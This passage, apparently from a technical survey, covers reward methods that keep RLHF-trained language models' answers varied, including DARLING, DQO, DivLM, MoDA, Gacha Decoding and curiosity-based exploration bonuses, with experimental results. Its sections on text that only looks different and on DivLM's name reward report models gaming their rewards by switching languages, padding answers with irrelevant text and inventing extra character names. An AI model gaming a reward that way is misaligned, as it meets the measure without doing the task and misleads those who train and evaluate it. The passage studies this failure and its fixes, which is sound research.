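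Chen and colleagues used volume because average distance can reward a few clusters that are far apart. For example, if distance is 1 minus similarity, two copies of one answer and two copies of an opposite answer (similarity −1) have an average distance of 1.33, while four unrelated answers (similarity 0) have an average of only 1. The determinant of L + I is higher for the unrelated answers, at 16 compared with 5 for the clusters. Real text embeddings are seldom opposite, so this example exaggerates the problem. DARLING avoids it by counting two answers as either the same or distinct, with no extra reward for being far apart.

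They compared the measures by training a model to recommend a city for a trip and then asking it 100 times:

- GRPO led to Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times.
- Average distance led to four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85 of the 100 answers.
- The determinant led to 11 cities, with Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans making up 86 of the answers.

The effective number of cities, based on entropy, is about 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6. The determinant did better than average distance, but by a smaller margin than the count of 11 cities to four.

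The gains on ordinary tasks were more modest. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DQO solved 76.3 per cent of problems on one attempt and 91.2 per cent within ten, compared with 76.8 and 87.9 per cent for one trained with GRPO. On general instructions, DQO raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average reward from 5.65 to 5.92. That increase is weak evidence of a gain, because an appendix gives 6.56 for what appears to be the same DQO setting.

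### Credit for the set or for the answer

Poly-EPO uses the set-level score described earlier, which multiplies average reward by the share of distinct strategies, and has a language model sort the answers by strategy. Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20 per cent on mathematical tests in the share of problems solved by at least one of several attempts. Majority voting also benefited more from extra attempts, and the model solved a wider range of the training problems.

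The group of eight jokes shows how these rules differ when the rare answer is bad. The table gives the rare joke's credit relative to the group average, not divided by the standard deviation. The figures for Poly-EPO use all 70 possible sets of four jokes.

| Reward | Rare joke worth 0.9 | Rare joke worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | −0.09 | −0.88 |
| DARLING | +0.66 | −0.13 |
| DQO, α = 1 | +0.40 | −0.39 |
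| Poly-EPO | +0.12 | +0.06 |

Only Poly-EPO reinforces the worthless joke here, because the joke makes the sets that contain it more varied. DQO would also reinforce it at α = 2. Orney and colleagues intend this effect, for the reasons given earlier.

### Short stories

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) defines variety in the most detail. Its method, DivLM, trains on groups of ten stories written for the same prompt. A language model labels each story with one of nine genres, one of three styles and one of three tones, and lists its named characters and places.

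For genre, style and tone, the reward is higher when the labels are spread almost evenly. If eight of ten stories are sombre, one is humorous and one is neutral, each sombre story scores 0.33 for tone and the other two score 0.67. For names, the reward falls as more of the other stories use the same names. A story whose only name appears in five of the ten stories scores (1 − 4/9)⁵, or about 0.05, and a story with a unique name scores 1. The formula uses the fifth power because a weaker penalty did not reduce the repetition for long.

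Before applying these rewards, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained a base model for DivLM on passages from 150 books, then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding back 60 per cent of the difference in weights between the instruction-tuned model and the base model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The diversity score averages the four rewards and runs from 0 to 1. Embedding distance was not part of the training reward.

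| Version | Diversity score | Embedding distance | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 0.378 | 0.125 | 73% |
| Diversity training only | 0.447 | 0.167 | 99% |
| Book training only | 0.570 | 0.174 | 11% |
| Both | 0.705 | 0.226 | 99% |

Human stories written for the same prompts had an embedding distance of 0.297, so the full method closed more than half of the gap. The diversity reward raised the score by only 0.07 when training started from the original model, compared with 0.135 when it followed the book training. A group reward can reinforce only answers that appear in the group, and the original model rarely wrote anything unusual.

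In a human evaluation, three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on scales from 1 to 5. DivLM scored 3.87 for diversity and 4.02 for quality, and DQO scored 2.82 and 4.01. The raters didn't score the original model, so the evaluation doesn't show how much more variety people noticed after training.

### Text that only looks different

Diversity scores are also open to reward hacking. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model then wrote text in other languages or added reflections after the final answer about how hard the problem had been. The checker graded only the final answer, so these additions raised the diversity score without affecting correctness. Accuracy on one attempt was 22.5 per cent, slightly below GRPO's 23.4 per cent.

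The classifier that compared solution strategies raised accuracy to 26.9 per cent. For general requests, the word-sequence reward matched DARLING in judged quality but produced 3.59 distinct answers, compared with DARLING's 5.49. Comparing meaning therefore worked better than comparing word sequences in both settings, although the answers about random numbers suggest that explanations can still make similar answers look distinct.

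Chen and colleagues found that DQO, which measures differences with embeddings, also led the model to pad its answers. When the reward was for correct final answers, the model first earned that reward and then added irrelevant text to make its answers differ. They switched to a reward model that scored the whole response, even for mathematics, and accuracy on one attempt stayed close to GRPO's. However, developers who train on automatic checks would have to give up their most reliable reward to do the same. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation.

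DivLM's first reward for names had a different loophole. It averaged repetition over all the names in a story, so adding unique names raised the score without removing a repeated one. Suppose every story in a group of ten has a heroine called Mara. A story with no other names scores 0, but one with nine more characters, all with unique names, has an average repetition of 0.1 and scores 0.59.

The model learned to exploit this loophole, and the number of unique names in ten stories rose from 28 to 62. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos fixed this by capping the number of names that could dilute a repetition at the number the original model typically used. With a cap of three, the story about Mara would score only 0.13. After the change, ten stories contained 26 unique names, and the number of repeated names fell to 1.5, from 4.7 in the original model. A direct penalty for unusual numbers of names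 worked less well, leaving 49 unique names.

### The choice of measure

The short-story experiments also show how much the definition of difference affects what a model learns. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced their four rewards with embedding distance, that distance rose slightly, from 0.226 to 0.230. This version would have ranked best on embedding distance alone, but its stories covered a narrower range of tones and styles than those from full DivLM, and scored lower on style than the original model's.

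DivLM has the opposite bias. The same categories define its training reward and much of its evaluation, so a large gain on them is expected. Plot is not among the categories, so ten stories could cover several genres and tones but share one plot. The human ratings help here because people could respond to any similarity they noticed.

The choice of embedding model mattered less. Chen and colleagues tried three for each task and got similar results. On general instructions, for example, the average reward ranged from 5.75 to 5.92. All three models could still have missed the same differences between answers.

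### Keeping quality while adding variety

A strong enough diversity reward can make the answers worse. In DQO, the weight on the added identity matrix limits how much reward a copy can lose. In a group of two answers, an unrelated answer gets 0.29 more diversity reward than a copy at the normal weight, and 1.75 more at a weight of 0.1. When Chen and colleagues tested the lower weight, the share of distinct words doubled and the average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Halving α brought the average reward back up to 6.04, but a developer has to find such settings by trial.

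DivLM uses a quality gate that counts a story's diversity only if the story passes at least two of three checks. The checks are whether it follows the prompt, contains no comments outside the story, and reaches an ending. Malformed text receives a penalty. Stories that miss the threshold still get higher rewards as they improve, so training can first raise their quality and then their diversity. MoDA, covered in the next section, also has a quality gate.

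The gate worked only when the starting model was good enough to reach its threshold. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos restored 40 per cent or less of the instruction-tuning difference, the model never reached the threshold or failed to stay above it during training, so the diversity reward had little effect. Restoring the whole difference gave high quality but left the model with too little variety to reinforce. The gate also tests only three basic requirements, which a dull story can meet, so the human quality ratings are better evidence that the stories were good.

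Another method in the same comparison, from Chung and colleagues (2025), weights DPO comparisons by the embedding distance between answers. Its stories had a slightly higher embedding distance than DivLM's, but fewer than 2 per cent were complete, and people rated their quality 1.79 out of 5. The experiment's 700-token limit may account for some of the unfinished stories. The stories also scored much lower for diversity with human raters than on automatic measures, perhaps because poor writing made the differences between them seem less interesting.

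### Prompts with one right answer

Rewarding difference can do harm when correct answers should agree. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, seven answers say Paris with a quality of 1.0, and one says Lyon with a quality of 0.3. DARLING gives each correct answer a reward of 0.14 and the wrong one 0.3, so training reinforces Lyon. When seven of eight answers match, this happens whenever the different answer's quality is more than a seventh of the others'.

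A strict checker removes that danger. If Lyon earns 0, no diversity factor can raise its reward, and the correct answers stay above the group average. The diversity factor does weaken the training signal, reducing each correct answer's advantage from 0.125 to 0.018. In the mathematics experiments, DARLING also compared strategies instead of final answers, so correct solutions with the same result could still count as different. The improvement on one attempt suggests that this worked.

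The evidence is less reassuring for a learned reward. On a set of difficult prompts, mostly mathematics and programming, the 8B DARLING model had a win rate of 31.1 per cent, against 33.9 per cent for GRPO, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. None of the benchmarks has a separate score for factual questions. Li and colleagues applied the diversity factor to a random sample of user requests. An obvious precaution would be to apply it only to prompts that people have marked as having many acceptable answers.

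### Repetition across prompts

Each group in these experiments contains answers to a single prompt, so the rewards don't measure repetition across prompts. DivLM could use the same ten names for all 3,000 training prompts and still receive the full reward for names.

Some of the variety among answers to the same prompt carries over to a collection of answers to many prompts. If the ten stories for every prompt cover all nine genres, the whole collection will too. This works for genres because there are only nine, but a collection of thousands of stories needs far more names or plots than ten stories can contain.

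DARLING improved performance on creative-writing prompts that were not part of its training. Its largest advantages over models with similar ratings were in originality and avoiding clichés. But the judge compared answers to one prompt at a time, so these results don't show whether the same images recurred in stories written for different prompts.

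## Experiments that supply randomness from outside the model

A policy can answer each input in only one way and still tell a million users different jokes, provided that their inputs differ. A service can arrange this by adding a random label z to each request. Users then hear joke y with probability

p(y|x) = Σ q(z) π(y|x, z),

where the sum runs over the labels and q(z) is the chance of drawing each one. If ten equally likely labels each lead to a different joke, every joke gets a 10 per cent share, even though the policy has no entropy for any single input.

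But the label has to affect the answer. If the reward is r(x, y), which doesn't depend on the label, the same joke is best for every label, and training doesn't push the model to use the label. The experiments below differ mainly in how they make the answer depend on it.

### Rater 101

In the discussion of janus's post, Gwern suggested putting each rater's number in front of that rater's data, instead of pooling everyone's judgements as developers usually do. The model would then learn what a specific rater, such as rater 56 or rater 78, would say. After training, a user could prompt the model with the number of a rater who does not exist.

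In Gwern's example, each of 100 raters rolls a die before answering a request for a random number from 1 to 10. The model can memorise that rater 37 said 4. It has no data on rater 101, so its best prediction is the spread among the others, about 10 per cent for each number. Sampling from that prediction gives a fresh random number, and asking for rater 102 gives another. Gwern saw no reason the supply of invented raters should run out.

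In this account, the new number comes from the sampler, and the label only keeps the model's prediction spread out. At a temperature of zero, where the model always gives its most likely answer, raters 101 and 102 would both give whichever number the real raters had rolled most often. Alternatively, the network may turn each unfamiliar label into a particular number, which would work even at zero temperature.

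Whether rater labels help also depends on the kind of training. A model that only imitates the raters' answers would learn the even spread without them. Labels become useful when later training pushes the model towards one best answer per prompt, because the best answer differs between raters. But a reward model can only give an unknown rater the average of the known ones. Suppose a number earns 1 when it matches the rater's roll and 0 otherwise. By chance, about 15 of the 100 raters will have rolled the most common number, so its average reward is 0.15, against 0.10 for a typical number. At β = 0.01, that gap makes the most common number about 148 times as likely as a typical one. Reinforcement learning on invented raters would therefore bring the collapse back, so the developer would have to train on real raters' labels and hope that the variety extends to new ones.

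It might not. The network could treat rater 101 like rater 100 and repeat that rater's answer, or it could ignore a label with only a few judgements. Real raters also don't choose numbers uniformly at random. If 30 of the 100 like the number 7, rater 101 will say 7 about 30 per cent of the time.

Gwern thought that even random identifiers, with no real rater behind them, might help. Evidence from small artificial tasks supports this. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) reports that models conditioned on arbitrary seed prefixes gave varied, original outputs even when they always chose the most likely next token. The seeds were unrelated in meaning to the training examples, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet understands why they worked. It leaves open whether the method is useful beyond those tasks.

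### Six numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA (Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment), the closest experiment to Gwern's proposal. Its labels are six sentences, "You are role 1" through "You are role 6", with no description of the roles. Each goes in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message. For each training prompt, the model writes one answer in each role, and the six answers form a GRPO group.

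An answer's diversity reward depends on its nearest neighbour:

d = (1 − similarity to the most similar other answer) / 2,

where the similarity comes from sentence embeddings. If five roles tell joke A and the sixth tells an unrelated joke B, the copies of A earn 0 and B earns 0.5. If the group contains two copies each of three jokes, every answer earns 0. DARLING would give partial credit in that case, but MoDA gives credit only to a role that has found an answer of its own.

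The roles make such coordination possible. Suppose there are six equally good, unrelated jokes. If each role always produces the same joke, and no two roles share one, every answer earns 0.5. If each role instead picks one of the six independently at random, an answer is unique in its group 40 per cent of the time, so the average reward is 0.2. The reward therefore favours roles that specialise, even if each becomes completely predictable.

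A quality gate limits this reward to acceptable answers. Before training, the developer samples five answers to each prompt from the starting model and scores them with a reward model. The threshold for that prompt is

τ = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score),

and an answer below it gets no credit for being different. Suppose the five scores are 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 3.5, and α is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration. The threshold is then 1.75. Adding 10 to every score would raise it to 11.75 and let exactly the same answers through, so the gate avoids the arbitrary zero point that troubles DARLING and inverse probability scaling. It isn't necessarily strict, since 1.75 is below the starting model's own average of 2.

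A separate quality reward rises with the score and levels off well above the threshold, so improving a poor answer still raises the reward. Diversity has 100 times the weight of this term. The reward also penalizes answers that are too long, drift into another language, break the format or mention the role, to discourage superficial differences. One of the other starting models, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages so badly that it needed a much heavier language penalty.

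### What the roles contributed

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 general instructions and 2,000 open-ended requests. The MoDA model gave 40 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, 122 per cent more than the starting model, which therefore gave about 18. On unseen requests from Jiang and colleagues' collection, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO and 0.185 for DARLING with its original kind of training data.

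Leaving out the role is supposed to restore the model's ordinary behaviour, so that a question about Einstein's birthday gets one plain answer. The evidence is the MoDA model's accuracy on seven standard tests without a role, which averaged 73.2 per cent, compared with 62.9 for the starting model. Most of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA (22.2 to 57.9 per cent) and HellaSwag (48.4 to 73.4 per cent). Mathematics rose by 2 points, while general knowledge and instruction-following fell slightly. When the models reasoned before answering, the average rose by only 1 point and mathematics fell from 90.3 to 83.9 per cent. The model therefore remains capable without a role, but it still differs from the starting model because the same weights are used with and without a role.

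Shorter training runs show where the variety came from. The embedding distances in this table can be compared with each other but not with the 0.482 above.

| Version | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | – | 0.132 |
| Numbered roles, no training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
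| Quality plus 10 × diversity, no gate | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Hand-written personas | 70.1% | 66.1% | 0.194 |
| The same role for every answer | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The label alone had almost no effect, and the same was true of training the roles on quality alone. This agrees with the argument that a per-answer reward gives a model no reason to use a label. More surprisingly, a version with a single role achieved about 86 per cent of MoDA's gain in embedding distance, even though every answer had the same label and all the variety came from ordinary sampling. The gated diversity reward seems to have produced most of the gain, and the numbering added a little.

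The shades of blue support the same conclusion. If the 100 answers used only the six trained roles, at least one role must have named seven or more shades. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports no test with an untrained number such as role 7 or role 101, so Gwern's central prediction is still untested.

Without the gate, strong diversity rewards produced answers that were almost maximally different and almost always wrong. This is a reason to be wary of MoDA's most impressive figure, a distance of 0.909 on open-ended requests with reasoning switched on. Answers to the same question ought to have something in common, and 0.909 is close to the distances of the two versions that lost most of their accuracy.

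Quality on open-ended tasks was mixed. Without reasoning, the score on NoveltyBench rose from 4.58 to 5.47, but ratings of scientific hypotheses fell from 4.03 to 3.80 out of 5. With reasoning, the NoveltyBench score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one printed example, the starting model was asked for one well-received book and named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). In another example, role 4 was asked for a random reply to the chess opening 1. b3 and gave a second move for White instead of a move for Black.

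### A random string as the seed

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and rely on the model's ability to follow instructions. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) has the model write a random string and then use it to make a choice. To choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, a model might write "k7Q", add up the characters' standard numerical codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243), and take the remainder after dividing by 10. Remainders from 0 to 6 mean A, and 7 to 9 mean B. Here the remainder is 3, so the answer is A.

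The string does not have to be very random. Suppose the model chooses heads or tails by whether a character's code is odd or even, and each code is odd 70 per cent of the time. With one character, the probability of heads is off from 50 per cent by 20 percentage points. With the sum of ten independent characters' codes, it is off by only about 0.005 points, because each extra character multiplies the error by 0.4. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result and a weaker guarantee for strings whose characters depend on each other.

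The tests covered five models and measured the gap between the requested and actual frequencies, with 0 for a perfect match. On an uneven two-way choice, GPT-4o scored 0.117 in every run without the string, exactly the score of a model that always picks the likelier option when asked for a 70 to 30 split. With the string, its score fell to 0.0096, about the score of a model that picks that option 57 or 82 per cent of the time instead of 70. On an uneven choice among nine options, its score fell from 0.290 to 0.034. The only result that did not improve was QwQ-32B's on a fair coin, which was already nearly even without the string and became slightly worse with it, by less than the variation between runs.

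For open-ended requests, the model uses the string to steer a single answer. Misaki and Akiba report that this produced more variety on NoveltyBench than paraphrased prompts or a higher temperature did, with no loss of quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested the method on Qwen3-8B, where it worked poorly. The model named about 16 shades of blue, fewer than without the string, and its NoveltyBench score dropped from 4.90 to 0.46. The reason may be that an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at the extra steps.

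This randomness still comes from inside the model, since the sampler chooses the characters. The method applies it to the choice of string, where raters had no favourite, instead of directly to the choice of answer. If training or a zero temperature made the model write the same string every time, every user would get the same answer again. A service can prevent this by generating the string itself and adding it to the prompt.

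### Temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more randomness from the sampler. It replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales, so a temperature T above 1 narrows the gaps between probabilities. In the earlier example with three jokes at β = 0.02, the top joke had 97.4 per cent of the probability. If each joke were a single token, a temperature of 1.5 would lower its share to 90 per cent, and a temperature of 2 to 81 per cent. In longer texts, the added randomness also produces more poorly chosen words.

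More elaborate sampling rules have not clearly solved this. Min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is low compared with the most likely one, so that a higher temperature does less damage. When Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed human ratings collected by min-p's developers, they found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. The services that provide Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also don't let users change the temperature when the model reasons before answering.

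### Lists and outside dice

When a prompt requests several answers in one reply, the model can take into account those it has already written. Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that also requests probabilities, to get around raters' bias towards typical text. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the user requests five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and the model assigns 0.35 to the first joke and 0.25 to the second. A program then draws one joke according to those probabilities, so the final choice no longer depends on how concentrated the model's own sampling is.

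Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities, and a version that also asked for probabilities covered 87.2 per cent. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent. When the instructions were in the system prompt, asking for probabilities was slightly better for both models.

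A fixed list also limits the variety. If every request produces the same five jokes and a program picks one at random, each joke will go to about 200,000 of every million users. Making the list longer helps only until the model starts adding repeated or poor answers.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using random numbers several times within one answer. For a story, the model first decides which choices will shape it, such as the setting and the main character. It lists options for the first choice, and an external random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next choice in light of that pick, and repeats the process for the remaining choices before writing the story. Five options at each of six steps allow 15,625 different plans, even if the model's lists are completely predictable. Earlier picks can also lead to ideas that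 might never appear in a general list of plots, such as gladiators in a story set in ancient Rome.

Geng and colleagues compared methods on open-ended requests with Claude Opus 4.8, counting only answers with at least 95 per cent of the average quality of direct sampling. With 256 answers per prompt, Gacha Decoding had 7.1 times the Vendi score of direct sampling. It needed about 55 answers to match the score of 256 from plain lists, 23 to match 256 from random personas, 12 to match 256 from Verbalized Sampling and 7 to match 256 from random strings. These comparisons don't account for computation, and each Gacha answer takes several extra rounds of listing and choosing.

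The gains persisted when the model always chose its most likely next token, so the variety came from the dice. Diversity also rose as the underlying models became better at following instructions, although their token entropy fell. If that holds generally, the concentration that RLHF produces matters less for a system that draws its own random numbers, because the model only has to produce good lists and follow the plan.

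### Training a model to list its answers

A developer can also train the model directly to produce the list. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give several distinct answers in a single reply, with one point for each correct answer and a separate reward for avoiding repeats. Because the whole list is one reply, a reward that scores each reply separately can favour variety within the list.

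The table covers three tests: diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms, questions with some of the evidence removed, and short programs. It compares three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer, a list from that same model, and a list from the model trained on lists.

| Test and measure | Three replies | List by prompt only | List training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: correct answers per set | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
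| Diagnosis: accuracy of one answer | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Questions: correct answers per set | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Questions: accuracy of one answer | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Programs: correct answers per set | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Programs: accuracy of one answer | 29% | 35% | 49% |

For lists, "one answer" means the first item. In the diagnosis test, the first item was 8 points less accurate than a single reply, but the prompt alone produced the same drop, so the training is probably not the cause. List training also used fewer tokens per set of diagnoses (677 compared with 1,191) because the model reasoned once instead of three times.

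Another version trains the model to attach a confidence to each answer, with a Brier penalty for errors. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis at 0.30 each. A doctor would want to see all three rather than one picked at random. For jokes, a program could pick from the list at random, as in Verbalized Sampling, but the developer would have no correct answers to train the list against.

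### Who draws the label

Gwern's complaint that standard RLHF cannot learn a randomised strategy still holds for each fixed input. These methods avoid this limit by changing the input or choosing among listed answers, and the reward need not depend on the answers other users receive. MoDA is a partial exception because it compares answers during training, but someone must still choose a role for the finished model.

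That makes whoever runs the service responsible for variety. If a company put "You are role 3" in every system prompt, and role 3 always told the same joke, a million people would hear that joke. If the company instead picked one of six such roles at random for each request, about 167,000 people would hear each of six jokes. The company would also have to pick again for every conversation. Tying a role to each user's account would vary the jokes between users, but a writer who opened five chats to collect story ideas could get the same idea five times.

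A fresh random draw is less effective at reducing repetition across prompts. MoDA compares answers to one prompt at a time, and the word "midnight" appears in both one of its book titles and the name of a cocktail, the Midnight Mallard. The dice rolls in Gacha Decoding likewise don't depend on the names used in earlier stories.

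## Experiments with exploration bonuses and memory of earlier answers

The methods in the previous section vary a model's answers without keeping a record of them. A training program can also record what the policy has tried and add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for rare answers or situations. Researchers designed these bonuses to help a policy find good answers during training, but a policy that tries many answers in training can still end up giving only one.

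If the two jokes worth 1.0 and 0.9 each earn a bonus of 0.2/√N, where N counts how often the policy has told that joke so far, the weaker joke's bonus falls to 0.1 by its fourth telling. Its total is then 1.0, which the better joke earns even with no bonus. After that the better joke always earns more, and without a KL penalty training settles on it. By contrast, a penalty of 0.2 times the share of the other answers in the current group that tell the same joke never fades, and it leads to the 75 to 25 split calculated earlier.

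Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) draw the same distinction in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They point out that in reinforcement learning theory, the goal of exploration is usually to find a single best policy that makes no random choices.

Variety can also help training without a bonus. In *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on text that mixed passages from a base model and an instruction-tuned one, with markers around the base model's passages. They then trained it on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. It scored about 4 per cent higher on one test and 5 points higher on another than the usual Qwen3-8B after the same training. These are gains in accuracy, so they don't show that the final answers stayed varied.

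### Curiosity as a bonus

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added an exploration bonus to RLHF itself. The bonus applies to single tokens and depends on how well a small network predicts each token's effect:

1. The reference model reads the prompt and the answer so far and converts them into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text.
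2. The policy chooses the next token. From the list and the token, the small network predicts what the list will become.
3. The program adds the token, computes the new list and measures how far off the prediction was. A larger error earns a larger bonus, but the policy's most likely token earns none.
4. The small network trains on its error, so it predicts similar cases better next time.

The first time the policy tells a joke about a glacier, the predictions are poor and the bonus is large. As the policy tells hundreds of similar jokes, the predictions improve until the bonus is small. The memory of earlier answers is therefore in the predictor's weights rather than in a list of texts.

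Two details keep the bonus from disappearing. Sun and colleagues rescale the bonuses by their spread, so an equal fall in error across all tokens does not shrink them. They also never give a bonus to the policy's most likely token, so its alternatives keep an advantage however long training lasts. This second rule means the bonus is not a per-answer reward.

Sun and colleagues trained four small models on Reddit summaries and on general instructions. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt and measured the average embedding similarity between them, where lower similarity means more varied answers.

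| Model | Summaries: supervised | RLHF | With curiosity | Instructions: supervised | RLHF | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

RLHF made every model's answers less varied. Adding a curiosity bonus restored 6 to 18 per cent of the lost variety on summaries and 17 to 48 per cent on instructions. It restored a larger share of the lost variety in wording than in meaning. For Gemma-2B's summaries, it recovered 37 per cent of the loss as measured by the share of distinct word sequences, and 18 per cent as measured by embedding similarity.

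This variety came with little loss of quality. In all eight cases, the score from the reward model used in training was either higher than with ordinary RLHF or at most 0.03 lower. GPT-4 also rated the instruction-trained models 0.1 to 0.5 points higher out of 10 on MT-Bench. When Sun and colleagues applied the bonus to every token, instead of only the roughly 20 per cent that the policy did not rank first, Gemma-2B's summaries became no more varied and their reward fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

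Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made answers more varied and lowered their reward. The formula for the optimum predicts both effects when the reference model is more varied than the trained model. Kirk and colleagues, however, had found that a higher β reduced diversity.

Because one predictor learns from the answers to all prompts, it could in principle lower the reward for an idea in one story after the policy has used that idea in another. But it predicts the reference model's representation of the whole text so far, so its prediction may still be wrong when a familiar name appears in an unfamiliar plot. Sun and colleagues also had two models continue the opening sentences of 1,817 short stories, and the versions trained with curiosity wrote more varied continuations. They don't say whether they compared stories with the same opening or with different ones, so the result doesn't show whether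 curiosity reduces repetition across prompts.

### Counting earlier answers to mathematics problems

Mathematics problems allow a simpler record of earlier answers, because a program can check whether two solutions end in the same answer even if they share no sentences. Song and colleagues found that models gave fewer than 50 different final answers to a question on average, even over many attempts, so a program can count them all.

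Their historical bonus for giving answer a to question x is proportional to

min(1, 1/√N(x, a)),

where N(x, a) is the number of times the policy has given that answer during training. An answer that the policy has given 100 times earns a tenth of the full bonus. To stop the policy from collecting the bonus by attaching an odd number to its usual reasoning, the training update changes only the reasoning, not the final answer.

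This bonus helped the models solve more of the training questions but did not reliably improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it made the policy repeat wrong answers too often. One attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong, but the bonus still rewards a second and a third. They got better results by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer receives a bonus until its fourth appearance and a penalty afterwards. On the easier training questions they subtracted 1, which left only a penalty for repetition.

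Their other method compares answers only within the current batch of attempts at a question and keeps no memory of earlier ones. It subtracts a penalty from each attempt's reward in proportion to the number of other attempts in the batch that gave the same answer. If seven of eight attempts agree, each of the seven loses 6/8 of the full penalty and the eighth loses nothing.

The next table shows the percentage of test questions that the final models solved in one attempt and within 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The historical method here is the version that subtracts a constant.

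| Training | Llama 8B, easier questions | Llama 8B, harder questions | Qwen 7B, easier questions | Qwen 7B, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Historical | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The historical method did better with a single attempt in three of the four settings, while the batch penalty did best within 32 attempts in all four. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Qwen's results on the easier questions are the clearest sign that training with exploration can still produce a narrow policy. The historical method solved 63.6 per cent of them within 32 attempts at its best point in training but finished at 57.8 per cent, below GRPO. The batch penalty fell only from 62.9 to 61.0 per cent.

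Song and colleagues also counted the different answers in batches of eight from Qwen. On questions the model had not yet solved, GRPO gave 4.81 different answers per batch, the historical method 4.86 and the batch penalty 5.39. On solved questions, all three gave about 2.3. The historical record had almost no effect on variety within a batch, while the batch penalty increased it on unsolved questions. That added variety is useful when searching for a solution, but the result is weaker evidence about jokes, because each of these questions has only one right answer.

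Each method could also fail at the other's task. A policy could maximise the historical bonus by giving the rarest answer eight times in one batch, then switching to another in the next. Under the batch penalty, it could repeat the same eight distinct wrong answers in every batch without trying a new one. In the experiments, though, each method brought some of the other's benefit.

### How narrowing spreads between questions

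GRPO doesn't update the policy on a question the policy always gets wrong, because every answer gets the same reward. If training on one question had no effect on others, the policy would keep answering unsolved questions as it did before training.

Song and colleagues tested this by counting the different answers a model gave during training and comparing that count with the same number of attempts from the untrained model. The model in training gave fewer different answers, even on questions it had not solved. They call this a transfer of diversity degradation, in which the model's answers become less varied on questions it can solve and the loss of variety spreads to the other questions. The model eventually solved fewer training questions than repeated sampling from the untrained model would have.

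Part of the gap on unsolved questions may come from selection. The trained model may fail on some easier questions that the untrained model solves, and easier questions may get fewer different answers. But the trained model also gave fewer different answers across all questions, where both models are compared on the same set.

The formal objective treats every prompt separately, so a loss of variety must spread from one prompt to another through the weights they share. The model then gives fewer different answers to each question, but it doesn't necessarily give the same answer to different questions. Developers who exempt creative prompts from narrow rewards may not protect the variety of those answers, since training on mathematics could reduce it anyway.

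A simplified model in the same paper shows why counting works for mathematics. The policy makes T attempts, each time choosing one of K reasoning texts, which lead to only m different answers. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always giving the best answer. If trying one text reveals nothing about the others, regret can grow in proportion to T or K, whichever is smaller. If trying one text reveals which others lead to the same answer, there is a method whose regret grows no faster than √(mT log T), however large K is. The benefit depends on having few answers and being able to tell which texts share one, and a short story has no final answer to count.

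### What a record of all answers would need

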